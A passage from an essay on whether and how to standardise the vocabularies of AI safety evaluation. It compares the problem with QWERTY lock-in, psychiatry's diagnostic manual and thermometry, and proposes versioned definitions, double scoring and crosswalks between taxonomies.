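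In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economist Paul David (1985) explains more precisely how a standard becomes fixed, by asking why keyboards still have a layout from the 1870s. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competitors soon offered other layouts. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers used QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on it. David identifies three conditions that led to this, and each has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation.

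| Condition | Typewriters | Evaluation vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| The parts of a system have to fit together | A machine was worth more if typists knew its layout | A record is worth more if other people's software can read its terms |
| Costs fall as more people join | More QWERTY machines gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, and the reverse | More converters and records give laboratories a reason to use the same terms |
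| People can't easily recover what they have invested | Typists' training | Human labels, judge models trained on them, and years of comparable scores |

David uses an urn of coloured balls to show how early accidents can decide the outcome. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. With three red balls and one blue, the next ball added is red with probability 3/4. In this version the proportions settle down over time, and both colours normally survive. If popularity brings a disproportionate advantage, so that each colour's chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls, the probability of red is 9/10. One colour then eventually makes up almost the whole urn, and the early draws largely decide which. David adds that buyers' expectations can have the same effect, since a system may win simply because people expect it to.

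For AI, the more important part of the typewriter story is that manufacturers adapted to typists. By the 1890s, manufacturers could change a machine's layout cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn their skill. Renaming a field in a schema is like changing the machine, since it takes only a short conversion script. Changing what counts as an unsafe answer is more like retraining the typists. AILuminate's automatic evaluator learned from human labels, so a new rule could require new labels, a new evaluator and fresh tests of every chatbot with a published grade.

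Laws can make it more harmful to settle a definition too early. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point out that several provisions of the EU's AI Act rely on benchmarks, including those for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Those provisions don't require one particular benchmark, so regulators can still change which ones they use. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, reviewed about 110 studies and concluded that no benchmark is neutral. They deliberately collected studies that criticize benchmarks, so their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does.

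### Whether lock-in preserves bad choices

A standard that is hard to abandon isn't necessarily a bad one. David believed that the typewriter industry had settled too early on the wrong layout, QWERTY, and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard recovered its cost within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis examined the typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. David returned to the subject in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), and the example remains disputed.

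Railways are a better example. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history website EH.net, new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another. Compatibility outweighed the engineers' technical judgement, whatever the merits of QWERTY. David left open how much of the economy works the way the keyboard story describes.

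So far, AI evaluation has had more trouble with vocabularies that people don't adopt or stop using than with definitions settled too early. Few people adopted ML-Schema, Papers with Code closed, and OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation platform for shutdown. AILuminate's list of hazards is the most likely to become locked in, because other developers have begun to train safety filters on it. If the list fixes a poor definition, it will probably do so through its labels and those filters.

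### Who gets to choose

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) examine how AI evaluations gain authority. They write that in other industries, people first negotiate a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it. In AI, companies and others release evaluations first, and both companies and policymakers talk about them as if they were standards. The evaluations thereby gain legitimacy without anyone having consulted the people affected.

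Abdu and Jacobs believe this shifts power to the companies that write the tests. A company that writes a test of child safety or election misinformation begins to look like an expert on children or elections, and specialists in civil rights or consumer protection lose influence. Some organisations openly acknowledge that benchmarks have a political role. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

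Another of their examples is weaker. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was far less developed than that of testing cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money for measurement research so that a testing regime would work. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation, but in the passage they quote, Amodei doesn't ask legislators to wait.

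The worry about partisan definitions has firmer support. In June 2025 the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following month the government's AI Action Plan called for international approaches to AI that reflect "American values". A definition of harm written under one government may not suit the next government or other countries.

Abdu and Jacobs write about evaluations rather than metadata, but their argument also applies to hazard lists. The group that drafted AILuminate's first list interviewed experts from civil society. That is more consultation than many benchmarks get, but much less than a formal standard usually involves. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that formal standards also have problems. Since the 1980s, small groups of companies have often written standards faster by leaving other interests out, and large firms have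 sometimes pushed for complicated standards to keep competitors out.

Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, with procedures that represent the public. This would mean defining some terms sooner, through a slower and more open process, although the objection to early definitions would suggest waiting. If they are right, who sits on the committee that defines "harm" matters more than when it defines the term.

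### Psychiatry's manual

Psychiatry provides the most worrying precedent. In the 1970s two psychiatrists could easily give the same patient different diagnoses. The third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), published in 1980, introduced explicit lists of symptoms to address this. Clinicians could check patients against the lists, and researchers in different cities could be more confident that they were studying similar patients.

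Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, later criticized researchers, funders and drug regulators for treating these categories as real diseases with distinct causes, when they were meant as working definitions. He called this mistake reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. Many patients met the criteria for several disorders at once, which suggested that the boundaries were in the wrong places. Scientists who wanted to study problems that crossed those boundaries had to justify their work in terms of the categories they doubted.

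Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young, who observed that psychiatrists increasingly used the manual's language with each other and with their accounting departments, even though they frequently didn't believe in its categories. The manual could still change under pressure, and it stopped classing homosexuality as an illness after gay and lesbian advocates lobbied the Association directly. The advocates had a written category to attack, which is a point in favour of explicit definitions.

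AI evaluation could repeat the mistake of treating agreement between raters as validity, because agreement is much easier to measure. A committee can raise agreement by simplifying its rules, as AILuminate does when it checks medical answers for a disclaimer rather than for accuracy. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem with COMPAS. Its scores would probably match those of other programs that also use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and this would hide the weakness they share.

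### Thermometers and car crashes

The history of temperature is more encouraging. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang has described the circular problem that early makers of thermometers faced. They wanted to infer the temperature *T* from the height *h* of a column of liquid:

*T* = *f*(*h*)

Experimenters could not discover *f* empirically without already knowing *T*, which they could measure only with a thermometer. So they made provisional assumptions, for instance that water always boils at the same temperature and that mercury expands evenly. Thermometers built on these assumptions were good enough to reveal faults in the assumptions. They learned that the boiling point depends on air pressure and even on the vessel, and began to use the steam above the water as a steadier reference.

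In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found that he could test thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether those of the same design agreed with each other. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed more closely. Lord Kelvin then defined temperature through the theory of heat, without relying on any particular substance. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which people use each imperfect standard to build its replacement.

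*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same approach to AI. Alongside thermometers, it discusses cars, which are a closer match for safety. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers. As deaths kept rising, attention turned to seatbelts and the "crashworthiness" of the car, and European rules later widened that idea to protect pedestrians and cyclists. Crash data helped with the earlier changes, but protecting pedestrians and cyclists also depended on deciding whose injuries should count, which crash tests could not determine.

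| | Psychiatry's manual | Thermometry | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that could correct the definition | Little: few disorders had a biological test | Plenty: other instruments and physical laws | Some: incidents in real use, results from rival tests |
| Disputes over values | Frequent | Rare | Frequent |
| Money or law depends on the categories | Heavily | Much less | Increasingly |
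| Cost of repeating a measurement | High | Low | Low for automated tests, high for studies with people |
| Stability of what people measure | Fairly stable | Stable | Models change within months |

Some AI evaluations resemble thermometry more than others do. When Heron's office assistant emails a private file to a stranger, the company can see that it happened, so it can check whether assistants with low leak rates in tests also leak less in real use. If they don't, the test needs revising. Evaluations of bias and emotional harm are closer to psychiatry, because people who disagree about the definition will also disagree about which incidents count.

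Correction also requires someone to collect the evidence. If nobody checks a provisional definition against experience, it becomes permanent in practice. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that passes its tests but is often misunderstood by users. Developers who noticed this in real use could add a test of whether the code is readable. But few evaluations are set up to learn in this way. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

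### The cost of waiting

Some of the best arguments for standardizing now come from people who distrust standards. Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks have too much power over AI research, but they also describe how, before the field had benchmarks, rival schools of AI coexisted from 1956 to 1987 with no shared way to settle their disputes, which contributed to cycles of hype and disappointment. Abdu and Jacobs note that when nobody agrees on which evaluations are appropriate, companies can pick the ones that suit them. For example, if two metrics were both called "refusal rate", Heron's developer could publish whichever looked better that year.

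Waiting doesn't keep definitions open in practice either. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) observed in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that companies' safety policies and European law already depended on evaluations that had no standards. Without standards, companies and regulators will define terms one decision at a time, often out of public view. Paskov and colleagues also argue that tests that move easily between institutions save governments money and let outsiders verify a company's claims.

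Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* suggests that a field first defines its basic terms, then agrees informally on good practice, and finally adopts formal standards that can support detailed laws. Aviation took roughly half a century to go through these stages. AI has departed from this order, because European law came before agreed good practice. Still, the distinction between defining a term and giving it legal force is useful. David's account of typewriters supports this distinction, because a keyboard layout with 5,000 machines and no trained touch typists would have been easy to replace. Similarly, a definition of deception is easiest to correct while a few laboratories are trying it out.

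The main argument against moving quickly is that a dominant measure can eliminate its alternatives. Lotfi and colleagues recall that support vector machines outperformed neural networks on benchmarks around 2000, and most researchers chose the higher-scoring method. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, but only because some people had kept working on them. Researchers with unpopular definitions of safety will likewise need somewhere to publish their results.

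The benefits and risks of fixing definitions early differ between parts of a vocabulary. Agreeing now on how to record a harness version or the number of attempts has clear benefits and almost no risk. Most of the risk of settling a contested concept too early would come from requiring a single definition of harm, and separate, named definitions would provide much of the same benefit.

### Ways to keep definitions open to change

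Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could be worse than none, because models and risks change fast. They propose a permanent group of independent researchers to keep European evaluation standards up to date.

It could give every definition a version number, as Every Eval Ever does for its schema. Old records then keep the meaning they had when someone filed them. The difficulty is comparing scores across versions. Suppose version 2 of a definition of harm adds detailed advice on drug doses, and a laboratory applies both versions to the same 400 stored answers from each model:

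| | Unsafe under version 1 | Unsafe under version 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 40 | 60 | 1.50 |
| Rival | 40 | 42 | 1.05 |

Without the double scoring, a reader might think that Heron had become much more dangerous. When the International Classification of Diseases changes, health statisticians similarly code the same deaths under both the old and new versions. The table also shows why a single conversion factor would not work for every model, since Heron gives dosing advice far more often than its rival. Double scoring is probably the best of the methods for changing a definition. It takes AI evaluators little effort if they have stored the model's answer to each test item.

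Retired terms should stay readable. Maintainers of biological ontologies keep an obsolete term's identifier, mark it as obsolete and, where they can, point to a replacement. Deleting the term would make old records unintelligible, and reusing its name would make them misleading. Records can be updated automatically only when one new term replaces one old term. If a term is split into several, someone has to sort the old prompts again.

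Several taxonomies can also exist side by side, joined by crosswalks. This comes closest to the "plural evaluation regimes" that Lotfi and colleagues want, and it lets a school and a bank use lists that suit them. But the number of crosswalks grows quickly, because joining every pair among *n* taxonomies takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. The nine taxonomies in IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus would need 36, and a new version of any taxonomy could make eight of those out of date. Using one of the nine as a central list and mapping the others to it would take only eight crosswalks. However, distinctions missing from the central list would be lost, and choosing that list would reopen the original dispute.

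If a definition has an expiry date, it lapses unless a committee renews it, so its supporters have to make their case again. International standards bodies already review their standards periodically. ISO does so at least every five years, but five years is a very long time in AI. A committee may still renew a definition out of habit, and a contract that cites a lapsed one could be left with no agreed meaning. A safer rule would bar expired definitions from new tests but keep them valid for old results and existing contracts.

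The most cautious option is to standardize only what people report. Evaluators would have to state their definition of harm, prompts, judge and number of attempts, but could choose any definition. STREAM mostly works this way. This avoids most of the objection, but full reporting doesn't make results comparable. The approach also isn't entirely neutral, because whoever designs the form decides which facts to ask about, and members of the international network of AI institutes couldn't agree on how flexible such a template should be.

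None of these methods specifies who takes part in a revision. Star and Bowker describe a project that tested and refined a vocabulary inside a large organisation serving people with AIDS. The researchers met face to face with users, from health care providers to patients and activists, and paid attention to terms that carried stigma. They then took their findings to a large-scale vocabulary test sponsored by the US National Library of Medicine. A hazard list for chatbots could go through the same process with nurses, teachers and victims of fraud, starting with the classes on which raters disagree most.
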